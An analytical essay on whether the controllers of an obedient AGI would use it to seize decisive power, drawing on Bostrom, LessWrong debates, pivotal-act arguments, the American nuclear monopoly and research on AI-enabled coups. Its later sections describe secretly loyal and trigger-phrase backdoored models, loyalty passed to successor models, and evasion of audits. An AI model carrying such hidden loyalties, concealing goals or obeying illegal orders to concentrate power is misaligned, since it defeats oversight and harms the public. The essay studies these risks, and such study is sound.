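# Would the builders of a controlled AGI use it to take decisive power, and can their stated intentions be trusted?

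## Controlled AGI, decisive advantage and the singleton

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, from scientific research to military planning. The leading AI companies are trying to build it. Much of the debate about its dangers concerns systems that escape human control. A system that stays under control also raises a political problem, because the people who give it orders might gain enough power to dominate everyone else. The people in charge would probably say they were acting for all of humanity, and outsiders would have to decide whether to believe them.

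A commenter who writes as DanArmak gave the problem a concrete form in October 2009, on the discussion site LessWrong. The occasion was PhilGoetz's *Are you a Democrat singletonian, or a Republican singletonian?* (2009), a short post about whether American voters would want an AI to rule them. DanArmak imagined a group, perhaps a foreign government or a startup, that is building a "singleton", roughly a single supreme power over the world. The group says that its work is for the benefit of all mankind. It won't let anyone inspect the work up close, and it keeps its theories and technology to itself for fear of competition. If outsiders offer to help, it replies that their help is worth too little to justify the risk that they would subvert its goals. How probable is it, DanArmak asked, that the result will be friendly to humans in general and not only to its creators? (He also listed what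 an outsider might do, from bombing the group to defending it.)

DanArmak was answering another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, who had written that a singleton friendly to humans generally, even one that somebody else built, would be better than existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin). DanArmak agreed, but said that an outsider can't tell whether a proposed singleton would be friendly in that way. He also asked how anyone could make sure that the creators would not commit fatal mistakes, which even sincere builders can make.

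### The terms

Controlled AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work and does what its controllers intend. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reserve "AGI" for systems much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work, and stipulate that such a system could dominate humanity. Under the weaker definition used here, it remains an open question whether controlling the AI brings dominance.

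An AI's controllers are the people whose instructions it actually follows, and they may be far fewer than the people in the institution that owns it. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), KatjaGrace (2014) distinguishes the group that works on a project from the group that controls it. She adds that the people who run the project may not be the people who direct the finished AI. A firm with thousands of staff could have five controllers. If the AI had a secret loyalty, a disposition to advance one actor's interests without disclosing it, the official owners might not be among the controllers.

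Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other relevant areas that is large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether a national project could gain this advantage through propaganda and manipulation rather than weapons, the more obvious route. That report opposes any strategy of this kind but notes that some key decision makers take it seriously.

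The concept of a singleton also comes from Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. All singletons could solve global coordination problems, such as avoiding an arms race that would leave everybody worse off.

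The definition is also silent on purpose. In an email to a discussion list, Bostrom (1998) described the concept as having more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind. Efficient for what? On that, he wrote, the singleton hypothesis has nothing to say. (The hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and by 2005 he thought it more likely true than not.)

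### One without the others

Someone who builds AGI may not gain a decisive advantage, and someone who gains one may not end up ruling the world. Either outcome can also come about in other ways.

Controlled AGI need not bring a decisive advantage. KatjaGrace points out that very capable AI could collectively outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive lead, if many parties across society each controlled their own copies. New technology usually spreads this way. In a dissent printed with her summary, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely. A commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that the team need not outproduce the whole economy, since matching the armies of the northern hemisphere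 might be enough. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. But the required rise depends heavily on the starting budget. By the same arithmetic, a project that spends a hundred billion dollars needs a hundredfold rise, so the estimate is much less reassuring about a state programme or a very rich company than about a small laboratory.

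*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds reasons to doubt that even a rich project would gain a decisive lead. Progress may be continuous enough that no single step in capability is decisive. Rivals with large resources may steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and catch up if they have the skill to use and improve them. They may also sabotage the leader or attack it militarily before it can subdue them. A decisive lead is still possible, but a project could also succeed at controlled AGI and remain one power among several.

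A decisive advantage could also exist without controlled AGI. Bostrom names molecular nanotechnology as another breakthrough that might confer one. An uncontrolled AI might also hold the advantage itself, which is the scenario most of the literature on AI takeover describes.

The holder of a decisive advantage can also choose not to use it. The usual example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945. In the comments on KatjaGrace's summary, JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year. Lumifer doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing. It is therefore uncertain whether the American advantage was decisive, but even a country that could dominate the world might not do so.

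Finally, a singleton can form without AI or a conqueror. States could create one by treaty, as a world republic with real enforcement powers. Bostrom notes that the two most ambitious attempts at even limited world government, the League of Nations and the United Nations, grew out of world wars, and he expects that another catastrophe could speed up the process. He also describes a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can monitor compliance, joining benefits those who haven't, and the code might spread until it governs behaviour worldwide.

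Bostrom argues for a singleton partly because it could prevent a state, an elite group or an individual from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or appropriate enormous resources. Such a lead could itself produce a singleton, with the privileged group at the top. He suggests that a singleton set up before anyone gained that lead could distribute the benefits more fairly. Both outcomes fit the definition, so an outsider who knows only that a project aims at a singleton knows very little about what life under it would be like.

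### Obedience to controllers and service to everyone

In AI safety research, "alignment" often has a narrow technical sense. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Following a 2020 paper by Gabriel, they separate the technical question of how to build such a system from the ethical question of which goals it should have.

Suppose a president tells an AGI to find a way of keeping the governing party in office permanently. An AI that obeys its controllers would comply, while one that served people in general would have to weigh the interests of everyone who might want to vote the party out, and would presumably decline. Both systems could understand the request perfectly and have no technical faults.

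Alignment in the narrow sense makes an AI faithful to whatever its controllers want, but it doesn't improve their goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that if those goals are thoughtless or malicious, a fully aligned AGI will optimise for bad outcomes. If the system is also powerful enough to dominate humanity, its controllers could take over covertly or manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders.

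The two authors add that deliberate misuse seems to require at least some alignment, because nobody can carry out a plan for dictatorship with an AI that doesn't follow instructions. Progress on alignment may therefore increase the risk of misuse while reducing the risk of misalignment. They say researchers have to investigate this tradeoff case by case, and that some approaches to alignment need not, in principle, increase the risk of misuse.

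One such approach might be to build an AI that does not simply obey. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, is a real attempt to do this. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, highlights a passage that instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. On paper, that instruction goes well beyond alignment in the narrow sense.

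It is unclear how much protection the clause gives. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document. An essay in Lawfare makes a more basic objection, that power lies with the corporation that builds, configures and sells the model, not with the model. This seems right, because a company that can train a refusal into a system can presumably train it out again. Its leaders would then still control the system, even if today's version would refuse them. The clause is still worth having, because it could stop an official who can type instructions but cannot order a retraining.

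### Broad and narrow aims

A broad aim is to serve people in general, and a narrow aim is to serve the controllers or their faction. Even ordinary cases can be hard to classify as one or the other.

A democracy that used controlled AGI only for its own citizens would have a narrow aim, even if its government were lawful and popular and the AGI's controllers answered to hundreds of millions of voters. Even the most populous democracy contains less than a fifth of humanity, and the rest have no vote in it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* quotes a hope that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*: that democracies might turn superiority in AI into "a durable advantage" and be safe from conquest or sabotage by autocracies. The quoted sentence concerns who holds the lead and leaves open what people elsewhere would receive,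 or what say they would have.

In the 2009 discussion, PhilGoetz asked whether Americans would vote overwhelmingly to construct a singleton. wedrifid, a commenter from Australia, replied bluntly that other countries with the power to stop such a project would not tolerate it, however public the process behind it. A singleton that served one nation's citizens would be far better for most of those citizens than one that served a general, and somewhat better for humanity simply because it would serve more people, but it might make little difference to everyone else.

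A company that shares its profits with the world but keeps command is harder to classify, because sharing the money suggests a broad aim and keeping the authority suggests a narrow one. Its aim could be broad, since the directors may honestly believe that they will run things better than any parliament, and a person can serve others without taking orders from them. But generosity is weak evidence of a broad aim once the company's lead is decisive, because the company could then make every person on Earth comfortable without weakening its own position. Conflicts of interest are a better test. The aim looks broad if the company would keep paying out, and would accept a decision against itself, even when either threatened its command. If it would pay only while that was convenient, the recipients depend on money it can withdraw at will. Outsiders may be unable to tell which kind of company they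 are dealing with for years.

A group that imposes its own idea of the good on everyone still has a broad aim, because it means to serve people in general. It wants no privileges, and it may be ready to make sacrifices for people it has never met. In the same 2009 thread, Nesov distinguished between what people would choose now, poorly informed, and what they would choose if they were smarter and knew more. The group can't use this distinction to claim that it is giving people what they would ask for on reflection, because Nesov's version holds each person's values fixed and the group replaces them with its own. Nesov noted that those values need not match the values of whoever is asking. So a project can be entirely truthful about its broad aim and still produce a world that most people would have rejected. Evidence of a broad aim is good news for an outsider, but it doesn't show that the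 outsider would want the result.

### Use, beneficiaries and evidence

One of several separate questions in DanArmak's scenario is whether a project with a decisive advantage would use it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how it could do so: the leader stops all other AI programs, by threat or by war, and so makes its dominance permanent. A benevolent project might be more willing to do this than a selfish one, because someone who cares about humanity and accepts Bostrom's case that a singleton could end dangerous arms races has a reason to act that a merely comfortable elite may lack.

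Who would benefit from the holder's use of power is a separate question, and the answer can change when the controllers change. Bostrom warns that the usual remedies for bad government would be missing under a bad singleton. A badly run state loses ground to its competitors, its people can emigrate, and better-run neighbours give reformers an example to point to. A singleton has no competitors or neighbours, and surveillance might make a bad one perpetually stable. A mistake about who would benefit could therefore be permanent.

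Outsiders would need evidence to know the answer in advance, and the secrecy in the 2009 scenario makes that evidence hard to get. Honest and dishonest builders could both give fear of competition as their reason for secrecy, and it might be true in both cases. DanArmak thought that, given the stakes, any group watching another would judge it insufficiently transparent and reliable. He wrote that an effort open enough to satisfy most people would be so open that there would effectively be no separate groups. That is probably too strong, because openness comes in degrees and an outsider may be able to check some of a project's claims without joining it.

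## Would the holder of a decisive advantage use it?

The prediction that a project with a large lead in AI would use it to dominate everyone else depends on five premises: the lead is decisive, the people in control know this, they have a motive to use it, nobody inside the project can stop them, and using it looks better to them than refraining.

An outsider who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five are true at about one in three. That may be too low, because the premises tend to be true together. A very large lead is easier to recognise, and it makes an attempt to take power easier and more likely to succeed. The outsider could still be in danger if a premise is false, because controllers who wrongly believe their lead is decisive could start a war they can't win.

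### How decisive a lead could be

The value of a lead depends on what the leader can do before anyone catches up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both superpowers thought strategically important, including the atomic bomb, the first satellites and intercontinental missiles. He estimated that the runner-up trailed the leader by one month to five years, and he thought a gap in that range could be enough for a decisive advantage if AI improved itself quickly.

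In his example, a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. After nine months the leading project reaches what he calls the crossover, the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone working on it from outside. The leader reaches strong superintelligence three months later, in month twelve, while the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen.

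Copying the leader might not close the gap. Bostrom notes that a follower who is too far behind may be unable to absorb what the leader has discovered, and that an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. But he also expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seems close to a breakthrough, so a company with a decisive lead might not keep it.

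In the 2014 reading group on this chapter, KatjaGrace pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that others are improving about as fast as the leader in that period. The leader's advantage then depends almost entirely on what happens after the crossover. Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would produce a decisive lead, especially if they surprised most people. He said a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if the value of AI research suddenly soared. He thought this unlikely, and without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

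*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence among the main dangers. It estimates that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human one, overall research effort should therefore grow much faster, and the paper forecasts a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a five-month lead would be equivalent to the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs.

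That comparison probably overstates the leader's advantage. The same paper predicts that research will speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less where it needs slow or expensive experiments. A military lead also requires building and testing new weapons, so a large lead in software might take a long time to produce one. A rival only slightly behind would also have AI that speeds up its research.

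A rival with nuclear weapons is a harder obstacle. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), a paper on American nuclear policy, argues that effective deterrence needs only a force that can survive an attack and inflict unacceptable retaliation, and that superiority beyond that point adds no security. If this is right, a lead in AI is not decisive against a nuclear power until the leader can disable nearly everything the other side could fire back, or can bypass the weapons, for instance by manipulating the people who command them. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that, to dominate, the holder may also need to be safe from existing and future attacks, as well as able to destroy an opponent.

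In the reading group, JoshuaFox offered the Spanish defeat of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a lopsided conquest, in which a few hundred men overcame millions. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to European diseases and large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AGI would have local help too, and that a takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AGI advising one of them. For a controlled AGI, this seems more realistic than a laboratory fighting the whole world alone, since the controllers could offer a share of the gains to anyone who joined them.

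So a decisive lead is possible, but it seems to need either very fast improvement after the leader pulls ahead or some way to neutralise nuclear retaliation. Controllers might find it hard to know whether they had achieved either, because they would have to judge AI capabilities that nobody has used in a war and weapons that a rival hides. The Stimson Center concludes that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed the United States could dominate the escalation. An AGI could give its controllers better estimates, if they trusted it. They might also have to decide quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recalls that Robert F. Kennedy thought a decision within twenty-four hours would have made the Cuban missile crisis much more dangerous. At ten times the historical pace, the whole crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

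### Why people hold back

Bostrom's chapter gives several reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive advantage. He mainly wanted to show that these reasons might not restrain an AI that acts for itself. A controlled AGI's goals come from people but its abilities do not, so restraints that come from human motives should survive better than those that come from human limits.

The holder of a decisive advantage might not use it because its appetite for more is limited. Most people value additional resources less as they acquire more, so they won't stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A state won't usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion. Controlled AGI doesn't change this. A chief executive who already has more money than she can spend would gain little comfort from owning the planet. But the argument is weaker for goals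 other than comfort. Someone who wants to be safe from every possible enemy, or to convert the whole world to a creed, could always use more power.

People also follow rules that do not aim to maximise anything. They may refuse to do certain things whatever the reward, settle for an outcome that is good enough, or act as they think a president or an officer should. These habits could survive the arrival of AGI too, although an obedient system would presumably give its controllers a persuasive justification for breaking them if asked.

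Uncertainty about the outcome is a more fragile restraint. Bostrom observes that even revolutions that overthrow the old order often fail to produce what their leaders promised, and that this makes people wary of irreversible acts without precedent. Controllers who got much better advice from their AGI than any revolutionary ever had would have less reason to be wary.

A group that seizes power must also worry about its own members. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could take power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to uphold the rules that prevent the first step. A single unified AI doesn't have this problem, but the controllers of an obedient AI do, because they can still betray one another. The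 risk of betrayal shrinks as the number of controllers falls, and it disappears if the AI answers to one person.

The builders of a controlled AGI would also need fewer helpers to take power. KatjaGrace noted that even if the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, a small group within it would have found that hard, because it would have needed the cooperation of a large part of the country. Loyal AI could reduce that dependence by replacing human staff.

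Finally, takeovers are destructive. Conquering the world by nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable destruction, even if only one country had the bomb. Bostrom asks what would happen if a country could disarm all others at the press of a button, without injuring anybody, or use extremely effective propaganda to persuade most people everywhere to lay down their arms. If the leader did this to benefit everybody, say by setting up a fair and representative world government, he doubts there would be even a cogent moral objection. One such objection is that people whose opinions an AI has engineered haven't agreed to the new government in any ordinary sense, and they have only the controllers' word that it will be fair.

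Controlled AGI would therefore weaken most of the restraints that exist because taking power is difficult. Whether the controllers took power would then depend largely on their character and on whether they needed one another's consent.

### Whether anyone is trustworthy enough

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see the tradeoff between misalignment and misuse as a dilemma, because either could end in catastrophe. The misuse half depends on the premise that no human is trustworthy enough to hold so much power. They call this plausible without arguing for it at length, though elsewhere in the paper they say that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely.

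The premise is probably false as a claim about every human being. Some people decline to take what they could get away with taking, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves accept that designers might be moral enough, or under tight enough control, not to misuse AGI. They consider this arrangement unstable because it relies on continued goodwill or supervision, and the supervisor could be a dictator who forces the designers to cooperate.

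The dilemma remains even if not every holder of a decisive advantage would use it. Suppose nine in ten people are trustworthy, and ten people can each use the AGI alone. If their characters are independent, the chance that all ten are trustworthy is only about 35%. The same calculation applies if ten leaders hold the power one after another. People who reach the top of a leading AI project have also usually competed for the position, and they may want power more than most people do.

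The rules for using the AGI matter at least as much as the people. If all ten had to agree before it did anything drastic, a single trustworthy member could block a takeover, and the group would very likely include at least one. This assumes that the others cannot remove a member who objects, and that the members didn't choose one another for being like-minded. The premise is therefore much more convincing where one person can act alone than where many independent people each hold a veto.

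An AI might also not help its controllers take power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish a system whose goals match its controllers' current goals from one that keeps following those goals as they change. The first kind would be a poor tool for a long conspiracy, since it might stop cooperating when the conspirators' plans changed. It could also end up under nobody's control, which is the other half of the dilemma.

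### Fear of a rival

Controllers who compare domination with a comfortable status quo may decide to leave things alone. A dangerous rival makes the status quo less comfortable. Suppose that the controllers value a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at −200, and that the attempt costs 10 either way. If *p* is the chance of success, acting is worth

100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) − 10 = 300*p* − 210.

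If waiting is worth 0, acting is better than waiting only when *p* is above 70%. Suppose instead that waiting carries a 30% risk that a rival will take power, an outcome worth −200. Waiting is then worth −60, and acting is better when *p* is above 50%.

The numbers are invented, but the same formula also applies to controllers who place no value on ruling in itself.

| Value of success to the controllers | Risk that a rival takes power if they wait | Acting pays above |
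|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 70% |
| 100 | 30% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | never |
| 0 | 30% | 75% |

These reluctant controllers would attempt a takeover if they faced the rival and were at least fairly confident of success, but they would never attempt one without the rival. A limited desire for power is therefore weak protection against a defensive takeover, and a project could truthfully say that it didn't want to rule the world and still end up trying to.

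The calculation leaves out a lot. Controllers can wait a month and then reconsider. They may have options between a takeover and doing nothing, such as an agreement with the rival. And people who refuse on principle to seize power won't make the calculation at all.

Some people concerned about AI safety have used a version of this defensive reasoning to argue for a "pivotal act", a single act large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, criticised the proposal that the first team with safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, perhaps through hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, mass media campaigns or threats. He had met at least a dozen people who were serious about this, though he believed at the time that the successful AI laboratories did not share their view.

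Critch agrees with them that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he denies that the first team must attack the rest. Long before it has AGI, the team will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral and influential outsiders who could then help regulate the technology. If regulation cut the rival's chance in the example from 30% to 10%, the threshold for controllers who value success at 100 would rise from 50% to about 63%.

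He also argues that planning a pivotal act does damage years before anyone could carry it out. The team would have to hire people who tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. It would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and as it grew, its members would begin to distrust colleagues who disagreed. If they obtained a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Departing staff would spread news of the plan, and other companies, fearing for their property and even their physical safety, would race harder and take more risks. In the example, if two projects each saw a 45% risk from the other, both would find it worth acting above a 40% chance of success, so each side's precautions could make the other more likely to strike.

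Critch thinks that humanity should have tools to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has leaked onto the internet, but that AGI companies should not be the ones planning to build those tools. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes reaching safety through many acts by many people and institutions. This would be harder to coordinate but might involve less extreme risks.

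Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks a pivotal act is necessary, replied in the comments on Critch's sequel. One of Critch's examples was a worldwide network of devices that would disable any equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run it, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he chose his own example of a pivotal act, "burn all GPUs" (the chips used to train AI), to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Another commenter added that refusing to act is not safe if refusing leads to a greater disaster.

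Yudkowsky's questions are good, but they also apply to his own example. Factories can make more chips, so a team that burned all the existing ones would have to keep watching for new ones and burn those too. An act intended as a one-time emergency measure could therefore require permanent supremacy.

Much of this disagreement is about the danger of waiting. One commenter on Critch's sequel suggested that people who think disaster very likely by default may favour risky acts that more optimistic people would reject. In the example, controllers who were certain that a rival would otherwise take power would act even with a 4% chance of success. (A defender of pivotal acts rejected the comparison with a desperate gamble and likened such acts to the key that opens a specific lock.) An outsider who wants to know whether a project would use its advantage should therefore find out how dangerous it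 thinks its rivals are, as well as how much it wants power.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Throughout that period, it had a defensive motive to use its advantage. In January 1947 a senior army planner, Albert Wedemeyer, warned in a lecture that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years and could inflict a catastrophic defeat in a surprise attack.

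Bostrom points out that the United States could in theory have built up its arsenal and threatened, or carried out, a first strike against the industry of any country that tried to develop its own bomb. He names the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who advocated launching or threatening such a strike. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell publicly advocated a form of preventive war, while *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* maintains that he proposed a conditional threat to prevent a war. Even a conditional threat, however, works only if the other side believes that it might lead to war.

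The American government offered to give up the bomb, on which it had a monopoly, in return for an international agreement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an agency of the United Nations would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology everywhere, including in the United States. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that a great power caught cheating could not block the response. Stalin rejected the plan because the other members could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies, which gave him reason to think that the Americans and their friends would control the agency.

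Meanwhile, military planners were preparing to win a war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes successive war plans that relied on an early and powerful atomic offensive against Soviet industry. Some officers wanted to strike before the Soviet Union could. In December 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini urged the United States to redefine aggression so that its forces could strike first to prevent a surprise attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider the change and marked the relevant paragraphs for him.

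Advocates of preventive war could sound benevolent. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said that the United States should be willing even to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". That year Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him from his post.

Preventive war never became official policy. President Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile warns, however, that Truman was reading a later doctrine of deterrence back into a period when planners thought mainly about winning. The paper *Historical Trends on Preemption* says the most important reason for American restraint was probably a strong moral aversion to starting a war. It also mentions the diplomat George Kennan's belief that Stalin was much less reckless than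 Hitler, which made waiting seem less dangerous.

There were military reasons too. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry without appreciably weakening the public's will to fight, and might even unite the population against the United States. Soviet forces could meanwhile have overrun large parts of Western Europe. These estimates add to doubts that the atomic monopoly was ever decisive.

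Americans continued to discuss preventive war after the first Soviet test, and *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) follows the question to 1955. The rearmament Washington ordered in late 1950 needed about two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war in the Cold War was much stronger than many scholars realised. If he is right, American restraint was less secure than it looks in retrospect. Betts and Dülffer, two of the reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work, thought he pressed this point a little too enthusiastically.

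This case is hard to generalise to controlled AGI because several of the premises failed at once. The American lead was doubtful, military planners had reason to know this, and the officers who wanted to strike answered to an elected president. American leaders also had four years to think. If they held back mainly because an attack would not have worked, their example is no reason to expect restraint from controllers whose attack would work. If they held back because they thought it wrong to start a war, controllers of AGI might hold back for the same reason, but they could take over without killing anyone and might not think of that as starting a war.

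## How control could pass to a few people

A small group inside the United States would have found it hard to exploit the country's nuclear monopoly without the cooperation of many other people. AI loyal to such a group could reduce that dependence. Asking what "a state" or "a company" would do with AGI may therefore be misleading, because one or two people inside it might be able to use its power without the agreement of the rest.

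*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three developments that would make it easier for a few people to seize power: AI workers openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. It makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one. The officers had guns, but they couldn't run the country without other people's cooperation. Davidson suggested that a regime with sufficiently capable AI might be able to replace the people who wouldn't cooperate.

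Refusal is also hard to organise. Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters mainly need to convince everyone that they have already won, so they capture a radio station, announce their victory, and rely on nobody contradicting them. A small part of the army can succeed this way even if most soldiers would have preferred the old government. So a plotter would not need every military AI system to be loyal. Davidson thought a tenth might be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

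Mature democracies rarely face even an attempted military coup, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. This loyalty and expectation would not automatically carry over to machines.

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much AI labour there could be. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second. The human brain is estimated to perform between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI gets as much out of each operation as the brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. That range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast, but even a million workers would be a very large staff for one person to direct.

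### AI staff that obey the leader

Davidson and colleagues call an AI workforce "singularly loyal" if it answers to one person or a small group. This loyalty doesn't have to be secret. It makes a coup possible only if the AI is capable enough to replace the people whose refusal could stop it, the institution gives the AI their jobs, and the AI keeps obeying the leader when an order is illegal.

Obedience to illegal orders could arise by default, even though nobody would openly ask for a robot army that breaks the law. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to its human operators. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can argue that military AI should obey its commander. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do when a court and a president disagree about what the law requires, and a system that refused too readily would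 be less useful in a war. A government at war, or under threat of one, might deploy the systems before anyone had settled these questions.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that the American Constitution clearly aims to limit a president's control over the military. But its drafters did not foresee a robot army, and he could not be confident that the text would forbid one that obeyed the president. A court could still rule against such an army, but someone would have to enforce the ruling, which is much easier while the armed forces still consist of people. A rule that made the AI itself refuse to help seize power would be a stronger protection, as long as the leader couldn't change it.

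Loyal AI could also weaken resistance in civilian offices, where officials use discretion in carrying out orders and sometimes refuse them or tell the press. Governments also have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap, obedient AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce minor laws against opponents while ignoring the same offences by supporters. Loyal AI would be particularly dangerous in bodies that exist to check the leader, such as an electoral commission.

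### Secret loyalty

*AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes sophisticated secret loyalties, in which an AI hides whose interests it serves, from two simpler kinds of tampering: training a model to have a systematic political slant, and training it to misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase. People would probably notice a slant in ordinary use, and a trigger phrase is useful only to someone who can get it into the model's input. A sophisticated secret loyalty would be more dangerous because the AI could decide when and how to help whoever it secretly serves.

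If AI systems were made secretly loyal to someone, Davidson and colleagues think it would most likely be the chief executive of a leading AI company, though it could also be an official, a senior employee or a foreign government. A chief executive who had replaced most researchers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually one of them would design equipment for the army.

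A secret loyalty works only if the builder knows how to create it, everyone who examines the system misses it, and it carries over into systems that hold real power. *AI-Enabled Coups* judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. Researchers have since built small-scale versions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes its test models as the first of their kind.

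Davidson listed several obstacles to such a plan in the AXRP interview. Someone might run a new test on a stored copy of the model five years later. Employees might look through the training data, or have better tools for examining the model than the plotters expected. An army will also have hundreds of specialised systems rather than identical robots running one program. Contractors with their own reviewers will build these systems for armed forces that already worry about Chinese interference. A company might not know until very late whether it could get away with the plan.

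Filan also argued that executives who have taught an AI to conceal its goals should worry that it is hiding goals of its own from them. Even a 5% chance of this might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company ready to deploy the system anyway has already accepted most of that risk, and that training the AI to be loyal to an executive needn't make it more likely to have its own goals. But he conceded that a plotter would probably need to spread the AI through the military faster than rival companies spread theirs, so a company that took the danger seriously might hold back. The risk of hidden goals might therefore deter cautious executives, but it offers very little protection against overconfident ones.

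### Exclusive access

A small group might also have AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. The advantage would have to be large, last long enough to use, and belong to a few people within the project.

Control of the most capable AI could pass to a few people without anyone planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading projects to fall because training costs are rising, the first project to automate AI research might pull far ahead, and governments might merge projects for security. Access within each project could narrow too. A company has good reasons to keep dangerous capabilities away from most of its staff, but a chief executive or a president could demand an exemption. Today many researchers need the best models to do their jobs. Once AI does those jobs, the company can restrict the models to its leaders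 without slowing the work.

Competition could keep a few people from taking control. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* (2026), Basu notes that atomic bombs were used in war only while one country had them, and suggests that AI may also be safer if several parties have it. The history supports him less than he implies, because the American monopoly lasted another four years without another atomic attack. The AXRP interview contains a better argument for competition. Two companies that trained their systems separately could check each other's for secret loyalties, and a military robot could run on one company's AI while the other company's AI had the power to shut it down. Filan added that employees who move between companies take knowledge with them, which makes it harder for one company to get far ahead.

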